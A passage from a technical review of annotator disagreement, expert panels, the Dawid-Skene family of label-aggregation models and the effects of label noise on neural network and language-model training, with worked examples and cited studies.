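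Discussion clearly improved on a vote for only two of the six findings, fractures and oedema. Fractures are easy to overlook, but radiologists generally accepted one once a colleague had pointed it out, so the "any one" rule worked just as well as discussion. For oedema, the radiologists disagreed about how much fluid was enough to report. Discussion brought the panels closer together, but their alpha was still low, at 0.44. The smaller differences in the table mean little, partly because discussion changed how many X-rays counted as positive, which itself affects alpha.

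Agreement within a panel was much easier to achieve. The radiologists resolved 88 percent of their disagreements within two rounds, yet the two panels could still end up with different answers. On one X-ray, both panels discussed whether there was a pneumothorax and reached opposite conclusions. A unanimous panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would reach the same answer.

One likely reason is that a small panel develops its own conventions. The three specialists in Krause and colleagues' study initially disagreed about the boundaries between grades. They settled on definitions that all three later said were more precise than the ones doctors normally use. A model that scores well against such labels has partly learned to match one panel's conventions, which other specialists may not share.

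Conventions can differ even within a single project. The same study identified patients with possible swelling at the centre of the retina by looking for fatty deposits nearby. The deposits had to be within two optic-disc diameters of the centre in the tuning set, but within one in the test set.

Discussion can also give senior or confident people too much influence. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes a panel in which one member felt that not everyone had an equal share in the discussion, even though a facilitator was there to make sure everyone could speak. The member's concern was possibly due to one expert's limited clinical experience. The paper also cites evidence that taking the majority of individual assessments can be about as accurate as forcing a consensus. Duggan and colleagues made comments anonymous, which removes the influence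 of a famous name but not of a confidently worded argument. Neither they nor Krause and colleagues measured how often a panel adopted one member's mistake.

The final label also doesn't show how uncertain the panel was. A photograph on which three specialists agreed at once gets the same kind of label as one they argued about at length. In the X-ray study, votes settled any disagreements left after discussion. Radiologists could also answer "hedge" for nodules and pneumothorax, but the analysis counted a hedge as "present". One panel hedged about nodules more often than the other, which is why agreement on nodules fell after discussion.

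Bertens and colleagues suggest recording how certain a panel is of each diagnosis. They also recommend testing a panel by having it diagnose a sample of patients again without seeing its first decisions. Only 17 of the 81 studies they reviewed reported reproducibility, and ten of those reported it for the members' individual assessments rather than the group's decision.

### What a vote removes when standards differ

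If an annotator misses a microaneurysm in a photograph, a colleague can point it out. But when annotators differ only in their standards, a two-to-one vote records whichever standard two of them happened to hold and leaves the third annotator's view out of the data.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, argue that this happens in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowd workers. The workers disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts and on 950 test posts. On 405 of those 950 (42.6 percent), they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that annotators draw the line between the two in different places.

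The concentration is less striking than it sounds, because three labels form only three pairs, and an even spread would put nearly a third of the disagreements on each. Annotators disagreed most about posts in the "offensive" category (67.9 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for "hateful" and 35.5 percent for "normal"), but "offensive" is also the middle category, between "hateful" and "normal".

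A two-to-one split may be one annotator's mistake. If three annotators each mislabel a random 10 percent of items in a task with two categories, they will split on 27 percent of items even when every item has a clear answer. The majority will be right on most of those, and voting is meant to correct the third annotator's mistake in such cases.

Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three labels per post cannot rule this out, but they have some evidence against it. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. For each pair who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive", the researchers calculated the overlap, meaning the share of all the words highlighted by either annotator that both had highlighted. It was at least 30 percent for 73.1 percent of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Pairs who chose the same label overlapped no more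 on average. So most dissenters had noticed the same words as their colleagues, although they could still have misunderstood the words or the instructions.

Better evidence comes from *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), in which annotators labelled some comments twice. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment in that dialect was sexist, and they were unanimous on 65.9 percent of the comments.

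On hidden test comments with clear answers, the annotators were right 98.3 percent of the time on average. This shows that they were paying attention, but it is little evidence of how they judged borderline cases. The three Moroccan annotators read the same 2,325 comments, and the share each called sexist ranged from 33.2 to 55.3 percent, a gap too large to come from occasional random slips.

The repeated comments give a rough idea of how much slips contributed. Annotators saw 96 comments twice and contradicted themselves 6.6 percent of the time. Suppose all three annotators had the same probability p of calling a particular comment sexist, and differed only because each wavered. An annotator would then contradict themselves with probability 2p(1 − p), and the three would split with probability 3p(1 − p), which is 1.5 times as high. They would therefore have split on about 10 percent of comments,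 but they actually split on 34.1 percent. The sample is small and some annotators may have remembered their first answers, but wavering would have to be more than three times as common as measured to account for all the splits.

The majority label doesn't show these splits. About 43 percent of the comments labeled sexist had one annotator who disagreed. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted with the annotators' definition of sexism, and two smaller Arabic models that they trained on the majority labels. The three models disagreed with those labels on 9 to 23 percent of the unanimous comments and 30 to 45 percent of the disputed ones. But an annotator picked at random from the panel would also disagree with the majority label on a third of the disputed comments, so a model's error there often matches the judgment of the annotator who was outvoted.

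The HateXplain results are similar. A BERT model trained on majority labels matched them on 80.1 percent of the posts on which annotators fully agreed and 57.9 percent of the disputed ones. When it misclassified a post that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence was 71 percent. Muhumuza and colleagues also trained models on the individual votes, and these were no more accurate on disputed posts. However, accuracy meant agreement with the majority label, which is a poor test of whether a model has learned the range of annotators' opinions.

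Very different models can also score similarly against majority labels. On the combined Arabic test set, GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT, one of the smaller models, had average F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.77. Depending on the test set, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 51 to 59 percent of the comments that only one annotator had called sexist. The smaller models tended to make the opposite error, missing 31 to 56 percent of the comments that two annotators had called sexist. A website using GPT-5.6 Terra would remove more harmless comments and leave fewer sexist ones online than a website using AraBERT.

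Annotator disagreement does not explain every model error. GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged religious advice about women's dress as sexist, though all three annotators had judged that it was not. A project that keeps the individual votes, which it has already paid for, can distinguish such errors from disputed cases.

### The consultants' majority label

A majority label also worked badly for the 11 intensive care consultants. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained one model on the majority grade of all 11 and another on the majority grade of only those whose own grades a model could predict with a score above 0.7. They again counted an A as a prediction of discharge and an E as a prediction of death. The first model was right for 25.4 percent of the Swiss patients and the second for 43.8 percent. The researchers therefore recommend checking whether a model can learn each expert's labels before combining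 them.

The advice is a sensible check for carelessness, but the result only weakly supports it. Half of the patients were discharged alive, so a model that gave everyone an A would have scored 50 percent, better than either majority. Grades B to D always counted as wrong, which rewarded any model that often used the extreme grades. Consultants 2 and 4 were among the most predictable, and their models also identified the most discharges correctly, so the smaller group may have done better because it gave more As. The smaller group's advantage was slight when the researchers used several hours of readings and looser cut-offs. Predictability is also a doubtful reason to trust an expert, because a model can easily learn a simple but wrong rule, and good judgement based on many factors may be hard to learn from 60 records.

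Sylolypavan and colleagues also doubt that a "super expert" could replace the vote. The data were anonymous, so they could not identify the senior consultants and instead compared how well each model predicted its own consultant's grades with how well it predicted the Swiss outcomes. The correlation was 0.51, which they took as a sign that no consultant was reliably better than the rest. This is weak evidence about seniority, because a junior doctor's grades can be easier to predict than a senior doctor's.

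## Inferring the true label from annotators' error rates

Without correct labels, a project can't count each annotator's mistakes to decide how much weight to give their labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for medical histories, where several doctors had questioned the same patients and nobody knew the true answers. Its method estimates the error rates and the true answers together, and many later methods build on it.

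### The Dawid-Skene model

The model assumes that each item has one true class, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that they assign each label to an item of each true class. A noise transition matrix is the same kind of table for a whole dataset's recorded labels. The model also assumes that annotators' labels are independent once the true class is fixed, so one annotator's mistake on an item does not make another's more likely.

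Let π_k be the share of items in class k, and let θ_j(k, l) be the probability that annotator j gives label l to an item of class k. If y_ij is the label that annotator j gave item i, the probability of all the labels in the dataset is

L(π, θ) = ∏_i Σ_k π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij),

where j runs over the annotators who labelled item i. The sum over k is there because the true class is unknown. Fitting the model means finding the values of π and θ that make L as large as possible.

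If the annotators' error rates were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each possible true class for an item. Suppose annotators A, B and C are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time, whatever the true class, and half of all comments are toxic. A calls a comment toxic, and B and C call it harmless. These votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the comment is toxic and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is harmless. The probability that it is toxic is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so A outweighs the majority. A's vote multiplies the odds that the comment is toxic by 9, and each opposing vote divides them by 1.5, so it would take six annotators like B to outvote A.

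A full confusion matrix also lets an annotator's two labels carry different weights. Suppose a strict annotator flags 95 percent of toxic comments but also 30 percent of harmless ones. A "toxic" label from this annotator multiplies the odds that the comment is toxic by only 3.2, while a "not toxic" label multiplies the odds that it is harmless by 14. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, note that biased annotators can therefore be informative even if they are often wrong. An annotator who clicks "toxic" on 90 percent of comments regardless of content has no effect on the result, while one who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the model has identified them correctly.

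### From a majority vote to convergence

Inferring the true classes requires the annotators' error rates, which can't be calculated directly without knowing those classes. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets around this by starting with a guess at the true classes and improving it in rounds. A common first guess is the majority label for each item. Counting how often each annotator gave each label to the items in each class then produces a first confusion matrix for each annotator.

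Each round has two steps. The E-step applies Bayes' rule to every item, using the current error rates:

γ_ik = π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m π_m ∏_j θ_j(m, y_ij).

Here γ_ik is the probability that item i belongs to class k. The M-step recalculates the error rates from these probabilities:

θ_j(k, l) = (sum of γ_ik over items that j labelled l) / (sum of γ_ik over all items that j labelled).

A comment that is toxic with probability 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a toxic comment and 0.2 of a harmless one. The new π_k is the average of γ_ik over all items. L cannot fall from one round to the next, and the algorithm stops when L has almost stopped rising. L may then be at a local maximum rather than the global one.

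Suppose A, B and C label an unlimited number of comments, and the model assumes that the classes are equally common and that each annotator has a single accuracy. The majority label is right for 79 percent of comments. A agrees with the majority on 82 percent of comments and B and C on 76 percent each, and the algorithm starts with these figures as its accuracy estimates. After one round the estimates are 78, 70 and 70 percent, and after five they are 77, 64 and 64. By then A's vote outweighs the other two combined, and the share of correct labels rises to 90 percent. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and the estimates here need hundreds more rounds to get close to the true accuracies of 90, 60 and 60 percent.

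The algorithm can estimate which annotator is better without seeing any correct labels by comparing how often the annotators agree. A agrees with B on 58 percent of comments and with C on 58 percent, but B and C agree with each other on only 52 percent. If the annotators' errors are independent, the best explanation is that A is more accurate than the other two.

### What later models add

In Dawid and Skene's model, an annotator has the same error rates on every item of a class. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, allows some items to be harder. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which covers such models as a way to combine labels from several language models, gives the probability of a correct label as

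1 / (1 + exp(−α_j β_i)),

where α_j is the annotator's ability and β_i is higher for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 98 percent of the time when β is 2, but only 55 percent when β is 0.1. Mistakes on hard items therefore lower an annotator's estimated ability less.

The independence assumption also fails when a model ignores differences in difficulty between items. Suppose each of five dentists detects 60 percent of cavities. If all cavities are equally visible and the dentists' errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a given cavity is only 1 percent. But if half the cavities are obvious (95 percent detection) and half are faint (25 percent), each dentist still detects 60 percent overall, and the chance that all five miss a cavity rises to 12 percent.

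In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) fitted 18 models, including Dawid and Skene's, to labels from five dentists who had each checked the same set of about 4,000 dental X-rays for early decay. They then used each model to generate artificial labels and compared these with the real ones. Dawid and Skene's model reproduced how many X-rays each dentist had marked as positive, but not how the positive votes were distributed over the X-rays. The dentists agreed with each other more than it predicted. They count three models as passing the tests, all of which account for item difficulty and have separate error rates for positive and negative X-rays, but only the simplest had p-values above 0.05 on both tests.

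MACE, which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, is designed to detect careless annotators. It assumes that annotator j gives the true label with probability θ_j and otherwise picks a label from a distribution specific to that annotator, regardless of the item. Someone who always clicks the first option has a θ_j near zero. With five categories, MACE needs five numbers per annotator, while a full confusion matrix needs 20. However, MACE can't represent a person who knows the task well but mixes up two particular categories.

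Other extensions use the content of the items. Raykar and colleagues (2010) estimated the error rates and trained a classifier jointly. The classifier's prediction for an item replaces the overall share π_k in the E-step, and the M-step retrains the classifier on the new probabilities. Votes on one comment can then help label similar comments, which is useful when each has only one or two votes. CROWDLAB instead counts a trained classifier as one more annotator and doesn't require iterative estimation. Its developer, Cleanlab, claims in the documentation page *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators* that it is more accurate than majority vote, Dawid-Skene and GLAD. If a classifier learned from the same annotators, its predictions are not independent evidence, because it can reproduce their mistakes, as a model trained on ImageNet's original labels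 did.

### Gains over a majority vote

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) directly compares methods in a simulation with five expert annotators, five mediocre ones and two adversarial ones, who were wrong more often than chance. The table shows the share of correct labels. The weighted vote gives each annotator one weight based on estimated reliability.

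| Labels per item | Majority vote (%) | Weighted vote (%) | Dawid-Skene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| 5 | 87.3 | 88.1 | 94.4 |
| 7 | 91.0 | 93.2 | 97.0 |

With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene was slightly more accurate than a majority vote with five. Much of its advantage came from the adversarial annotators. When mediocre annotators replaced them, its lead over both kinds of vote shrank to 3.0–3.5 points. When error rates depended on the true class, its lead over the majority vote grew to 8.7–10.8 points, because the voting rules do not model this dependence. Simulations like this one are favourable to the model, since every item has a true label and the annotators behave much as the model assumes.

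Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to labels from 228 crowd workers, whom they paid to choose the dictionary sense of a word as used in a given sentence. The data covered 45 words, with about 1,000 sentences for each. Most sentences received 20 to 25 labels, and the labels cost $15,000 in total, or $0.33 per sentence. An earlier project had paid trained students about $0.70 per sentence, usually for a single label. For 42 of the 45 words, the model gave its chosen sense a probability above 0.99 in at least 80 percent of sentences, even though the students' chance-corrected agreement had been below 0.5 for 20 of the words.

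The study shows that many cheap labels can replace one expensive label, but nobody had an independent set of correct answers to check the probabilities against. The certainty of those probabilities also depends on the workers' errors being independent. Passonneau and Carpenter left out item difficulty and note that including it would widen the uncertainty about each annotator's error rates. Some categories also overlapped. In 19 percent of the sentences with the verb "meet", the students chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need" while the largest group of workers chose "satisfy a condition or restriction", which the dictionary's next version dropped.

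### Few labels per annotator

The model needs enough labels from each annotator to estimate a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues) compares six models, including MACE and Dawid-Skene, on four datasets. In one dataset, 294 players of an online language game sorted phrases into four categories. A confusion matrix for four categories has 12 free values, but half of the players labelled at most 13 phrases.

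Estimates from so little data can be far too confident. Suppose an annotator has labelled only one toxic comment and got it right. Their estimated chance of missing a toxic comment is then zero. If they now call another comment harmless, the product in the E-step is zero for "toxic", however many other annotators label it toxic.

Smoothing prevents such vetoes by adding imaginary labels to each count. With one imaginary label in each cell, the annotator's estimated accuracy on toxic comments is 2/3 instead of 1. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique to estimate annotators' error rates when ranking AI systems. The amount of smoothing can itself be a strong assumption. *VGGSounder* (2025), which presents a dataset of labelled videos, gave its in-house experts 50 imaginary correct labels per class so that the model would rely on the experts from the first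 round.

Partial pooling uses the data to set how much each annotator's estimated error rates are smoothed towards the average. It assumes that annotators' error rates come from a shared distribution, and estimates that distribution together with the error rates and true labels. The estimate for an annotator with three labels stays close to the average, while the estimate for one with 3,000 depends almost entirely on their own labels. Paun and colleagues found that models with separate parameters for each annotator generally did better than models without them, but could overfit when they did not pool information. Xu and Jurgens write in their survey that partial pooling best balances flexibility and generalisation.

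### Identifiability

More data will not determine annotators' error rates if different rates fit the labels equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if, given unlimited data, only one set of parameter values fits.

Dawid and Skene's model always has at least two solutions that fit the annotators' labels equally well. If we swap "toxic" and "harmless" in the inferred true labels and replace the annotators' accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, the labels they gave are exactly as probable as before. Han and colleagues exclude the second solution by requiring every annotator to do better than guessing. Starting from a majority vote usually has the same effect, because it assumes that most annotators are right. Neither remedy works when most annotators are wrong, a case Han and colleagues call an open problem.

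With two classes, two annotators are too few to determine the error rates from their labels alone. There are four possible pairs of labels, and their frequencies sum to one, so only three are independent. The model has five unknowns (two error rates per annotator and the share of items in one class), so many solutions fit perfectly. Three annotators give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is usually just enough.

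Projects that use language models as annotators sometimes use only two. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to the labels of two language models, using 400 human labels to set the starting values. The two models' labels alone could not have determined the error rates, so the result depends on the human labels and on the smoothing.

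### Correlated errors

Now suppose that B and C are two prompts for the same language model. Each is still right 60 percent of the time, but they always give the same label. A is still right 90 percent of the time and agrees with them on 58 percent of comments. Because B and C always agree, the error-rate model's best-fitting accuracy estimates are 100 percent for B and C and 58 percent for A. It gives every inferred label a probability of 1, although 40 percent of them are wrong. A majority vote would make the same mistakes, but it would not label them as certain or rank A as the least accurate annotator.

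*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a symptom of this problem. Two language models cannot both be wrong on more items than the more accurate one gets wrong, so the lower of their error rates is a ceiling on the rate of shared mistakes. When the error rates are estimated with Dawid-Skene, the measured rate of shared mistakes can exceed this ceiling, in which case the estimates must be too low.

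*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested the effect with 13 language-model annotators on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Six were versions of Llama 3.2, which answered 43 to 49 percent of the questions correctly, and four were versions of Qwen2.5, which answered 76 to 83 percent correctly. Methods that estimate reliability from agreement ranked the weak Llama group highest and did worse than a majority vote, although the same code worked properly on independent annotators.

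Berti-Equille's remedy is to give less weight to annotators in the same group. If k annotators share a base model, the method raises each one's term in the product to the power 1/k, so the group counts as about one vote. On 160 questions, this was 71.6 percent accurate, compared with 62.4 percent for a majority vote. On 10,000 questions the gain was smaller, from 67.4 to 70.7 percent. Grouping annotators by shared mistakes works less well because the method has to infer which answers are mistakes, and if a group is large enough to determine the inferred answers, the method treats its errors as correct.

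Discounting can reduce accuracy, since annotators may also agree because they are right. In 2,852 combinations of annotators and tests, it helped when the largest group was weaker than the other annotators and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish these cases without correct answers. On the 160 questions, every Qwen annotator was more accurate than the best combined result. Using correct answers to just 20 questions to choose the single best annotator beat every method of combining them on three of the four tests. The base models are small and old by current standards, so the exact figures won't apply to current models. But Berti-Equille cites large-scale evidence of correlated errors among more capable models, even those with different architectures.

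People make correlated errors too. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard ones. A shared bias has a similar effect. Suppose one comment in five is the friendly dialect greeting from the earlier example, and enough annotators take it for an insult that the model labels it toxic. Someone who labels every comment correctly will then appear to be wrong on 20 percent of them, and someone whose only mistakes are misreading every greeting will appear perfect. The model will give the second person more weight, which reinforces the wrong label.

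### Items with no single truth

On some comments, such as "You're being ridiculous", careful annotators disagree only because their standards differ. The model still treats one label as correct and any other as an error. Suppose seven of ten annotators call the comment offensive, and the model estimates that each annotator is right 80 percent of the time. With equal priors, the probability that the comment is offensive is 4⁷ / (4⁷ + 4³), or 0.996. The model thus turns a 70 to 30 split into near certainty and lowers its accuracy estimates for the three who disagreed. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that assuming one correct label conflicts with training a model to predict the full split, whether each item has many labels or few.

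A related problem arises when quality is continuous. *AGORA* (2026), which deals with language models that rate answers on a scale, shows that sorting continuous quality into separate classes keeps the error of Dawid-Skene's estimates from falling below a certain level.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) relaxed the assumption by giving each item a separate true label for each group of annotators. Within a group, the model works much like MACE. They tested it on artificial data with 150 annotators, 80 percent of whom belonged to a majority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid-Skene, MACE and majority voting became worse at recovering the minority's opinion, while NUTMEG remained accurate for both groups. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A project using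 MACE could therefore mistake good annotators with different views for poor ones.

The artificial data followed NUTMEG's assumptions, so the results show how well the method works when those assumptions hold. The method needs labels from every group. When the minority made up 30 percent of annotators, five labels per item were enough to infer its opinions with 92 percent accuracy, but when it made up 10 percent, even 15 labels were not enough. If annotators were assigned at random, about a fifth of the items with 15 labels would have none from that 10 percent minority.

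On real ratings of politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each demographic group's answers better than classifiers trained on MACE's labels or on the individual votes. On ratings of offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions about offensiveness varied mostly within the groups. NUTMEG treats differences within a group as incompetence, as Dawid and Skene's model does with differences across the whole pool of annotators.

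## What label errors do to a trained model

Votes, arbiters and error-rate models all leave some wrong labels in a dataset. The damage to a trained model depends on how many there are, which items have them, and whether they favour one class over another.

### Types of label noise

Researchers describe label noise with the noise transition matrix T, where T_ij is the probability that annotators label an item of true class i as class j.

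Under symmetric noise with K classes and a noise rate of ε, every item keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ε and receives each wrong label with probability ε/(K − 1), whatever its class or features. Class-conditional noise makes some confusions more common than others. Annotators might mistake trucks for cars more often than for frogs, but every truck has the same risk of a wrong label. Under instance-dependent noise the risk also varies within a class, so a blurred photograph of a truck can have a higher risk than a sharp one. The transition matrix, which gives the probability of each assigned label for each true class, then depends on the item x and is written T(x).

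Let clean(x) be the list of probabilities that an item like x truly belongs to each class, and let noisy(x) be the list of probabilities that it has each recorded label. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, write the relation between them as

noisy(x) = T(x)ᵀ clean(x).

For a single label j, noisy_j(x) = Σ_i T_ij(x) clean_i(x), where the sum covers every true class i that could have led to that label. Training with cross-entropy loss pushes a classifier towards noisy(x). The classifier will still make the best prediction if clean(x) and noisy(x) have the same most probable class.

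### When errors change the best prediction

Suppose a group of spots on retinal photographs look so alike that a model cannot tell them apart, but 60 percent are microaneurysms (class A) and 40 percent are dust on the lens (class B). The best prediction for all of them is A, which is right 60 percent of the time.

If 60 percent of the examples with the same features belong to class A and the rest to class B, the best prediction is A. If annotators flip a random 30 percent of the labels in each class, the share labelled A falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. A is still the majority label, so the best prediction doesn't change.

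If annotators instead record 30 percent of the microaneurysms as dust but never make the opposite mistake, the share labelled A is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the share labelled B is 0.58. A model that fits these labels perfectly will classify every spot as dust and be right only 40 percent of the time, even though only 18 percent of the labels are wrong, compared with 30 percent in the random case.

Under symmetric noise, the relation simplifies to

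noisy_j(x) = ε/(K − 1) + [1 − εK/(K − 1)] clean_j(x).

When ε is below (K − 1)/K, the bracket is positive and the classes keep their order. The best prediction therefore stays the same at any noise rate below 50 percent with two classes, or below 90 percent with ten. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, given enough data, certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy up to this limit without any correction.

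Random noise can greatly increase the number of labels needed. In the retinal example, it cuts A's lead over an even split from 10 percentage points to 4, so it takes roughly six times as many labels to establish with the same reliability that A is ahead.

Random noise also distorts confidence. A spot that is certainly a microaneurysm has only a 70 percent chance of being labeled A, so the ideal output for it falls from 1 to 0.7. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, found that label noise affects calibration methods more than it affects training. This may be because symmetric noise can change nearly every probability without changing which label is most likely. Adjusting a model's confidence to match noisy labels makes it match the wrong probabilities.

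One-sided noise moves the decision boundary, the point at which a model switches from one class to the other. If annotators miss 30 percent of microaneurysms, a model trained on their labels will classify a spot as a microaneurysm only if its true probability of being one is above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The model will therefore reject spots with a probability between 0.5 and 0.71, even though they are more likely than not to be microaneurysms. It will still accept a spot with a probability of 0.95, because 0.95 × 0.7 is 0.665, which is above 0.5.

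Label errors therefore affect ambiguous items first. Feng and colleagues make the same point about noise in general. If the correct label is always more likely than any single wrong one, noise can change the best prediction only when the input leaves some doubt about the true class.

### Memorising wrong labels

These calculations assume that a model's output matches the share of each label among similar items. But a large neural network trained on a limited dataset can also memorize individual labels, including wrong ones.

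High accuracy on the training data is no evidence that the labels are right, because a neural network can learn even random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network called Inception still learned every training label. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78 percent, about what guessing would give, compared with 86 to 89 percent after training on the real labels. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2 percent of more than a million random labels.

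Memorisation also makes a model's confidence unreliable. Feng and colleagues analysed the extreme case of a network that has memorised one noisy label for every possible input. The network assigns a probability of 100 percent to every answer, regardless of how many are wrong.

A network usually learns correct labels faster than wrong ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to 20 to 80 percent of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on separate, correctly labelled images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they learned the wrong labels. This is probably because an adjustment that helps a network recognise one truck usually helps it recognise others, while each random error has to be learned as an exception.

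Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed memorisation with little loss of accuracy on real data. Zhang and colleagues had found that such techniques often didn't stop networks from fitting random labels. The two results are compatible because a technique can slow memorisation without preventing it.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images to MNIST for every correctly labelled one. About 10.9 percent of the labels for each digit were correct, and each wrong digit accounted for 9.9 percent. A network trained on this data still reached 91 percent accuracy. Networks also tolerated noise that favoured particular wrong classes, as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any wrong one.

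Networks needed more correct labels as the share of random labels rose. In an experiment by Rolnick and colleagues, a network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 percent accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The experiment was also easier than most real projects, because it added wrong labels to a fixed number of correct ones. In an ordinary dataset, each wrong label replaces a correct one, and they found that losing correct labels did more harm than adding random ones.

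### What later research changed

Networks usually learn patterns before errors, but not always. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with random answers for some of the training sums. Early in training, the networks learned the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones. The same happened with MNIST.

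Liu and Lu attribute this to full-batch training, where every update uses the whole dataset and each wrong label can influence the model more than each correct one. Most large networks train on small batches, so this result limits the rule's scope more than it refutes the rule.

They also found that a network can memorise errors and still learn the underlying rule. When 80 percent of the training answers were wrong, the network's own output was poor. But when the researchers kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each unit's weights, the network answered new sums almost perfectly, because the memorised errors no longer interfered with the rule it had learned.

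*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a milder case, in which language models learned addition from data with some wrong answers. One training example gave the sum of 3012 and 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct sum for almost all the mislabelled examples, although they had never been shown those answers. They later memorised the wrong answers and still solved new sums almost perfectly. Because arithmetic follows an exact rule, a network may be able to separate the rule from its exceptions more easily than it could with photographs or comments.

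Memorisation can even be necessary. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) describes research arguing that many datasets contain examples with features that occur only once, which a network has to memorise to predict correctly. Suppressing memorisation may therefore also stop a network from learning correct labels for rare cases. Researchers still debate why a network can fit its training data perfectly yet do well on new data, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) shows.

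### Fine-tuning with wrong labels

Many projects now fine-tune a language model instead of training a network from scratch. They take a model already trained on large amounts of text and train it further on their own labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested how label noise affects three such models. One task was to classify reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which the researchers had flipped some labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

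| Model | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Even with 40 percent of the labels flipped, most labels for any kind of review are still correct, so the best prediction stays the same for all but the most ambiguous reviews. With unlimited data, the models should have lost almost no accuracy. Qwen2's accuracy fell to 57.7 percent, slightly below the 60 percent of its training labels that were correct, which shows that pretraining does not reliably protect a model from label noise.

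The figures are too erratic to support finer conclusions. Llama-2 did better with 30 percent of labels flipped than with none. On a question-answering task, its F1 score rose from 52.2 when 30 percent of the training answers were wrong to 73.9 when 40 percent were. The models also differ in size and in how the researchers fine-tuned them, so we can't tell from the experiment why Llama-2 held up better on the reviews. All three models are small and old by current standards.

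The earlier studies that the paper reviews are more consistent. In one, BERT fine-tuned on noisy labels first learned the general pattern, then levelled off, and only later memorised errors. Another found that methods which train only a few added weights were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20 to 60 percent, apparently because they can memorise less.

Early learning also seems to occur when a model learns to reason by trial and error, with a reward for each answer that matches an answer key. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) suggests that the model can at first become more likely to answer correctly even on problems where the key is wrong, because progress on other problems carries over.

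The type of mistake also matters when the training data consists of worked solutions. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites evidence that language models tolerate many isolated slips, such as a single miscalculation, but are sensitive to even a few logical errors that invalidate every later step.

### Human errors and artificial errors

Most of the experiments so far used random errors, which researchers can add at any rate. Human errors are usually more harmful. To measure the difference, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created CIFAR-10N in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* by having three crowd workers label each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which already had correct labels.

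The researchers trained the same type of network on several versions of these labels. For each version, they also made an artificial copy with the same transition matrix but with the errors spread at random over the images in each class. Trucks, for instance, were labelled as cars equally often in both. The table compares the networks' accuracy on correctly labelled test images. A network trained on the correct labels scored 92.9 percent.

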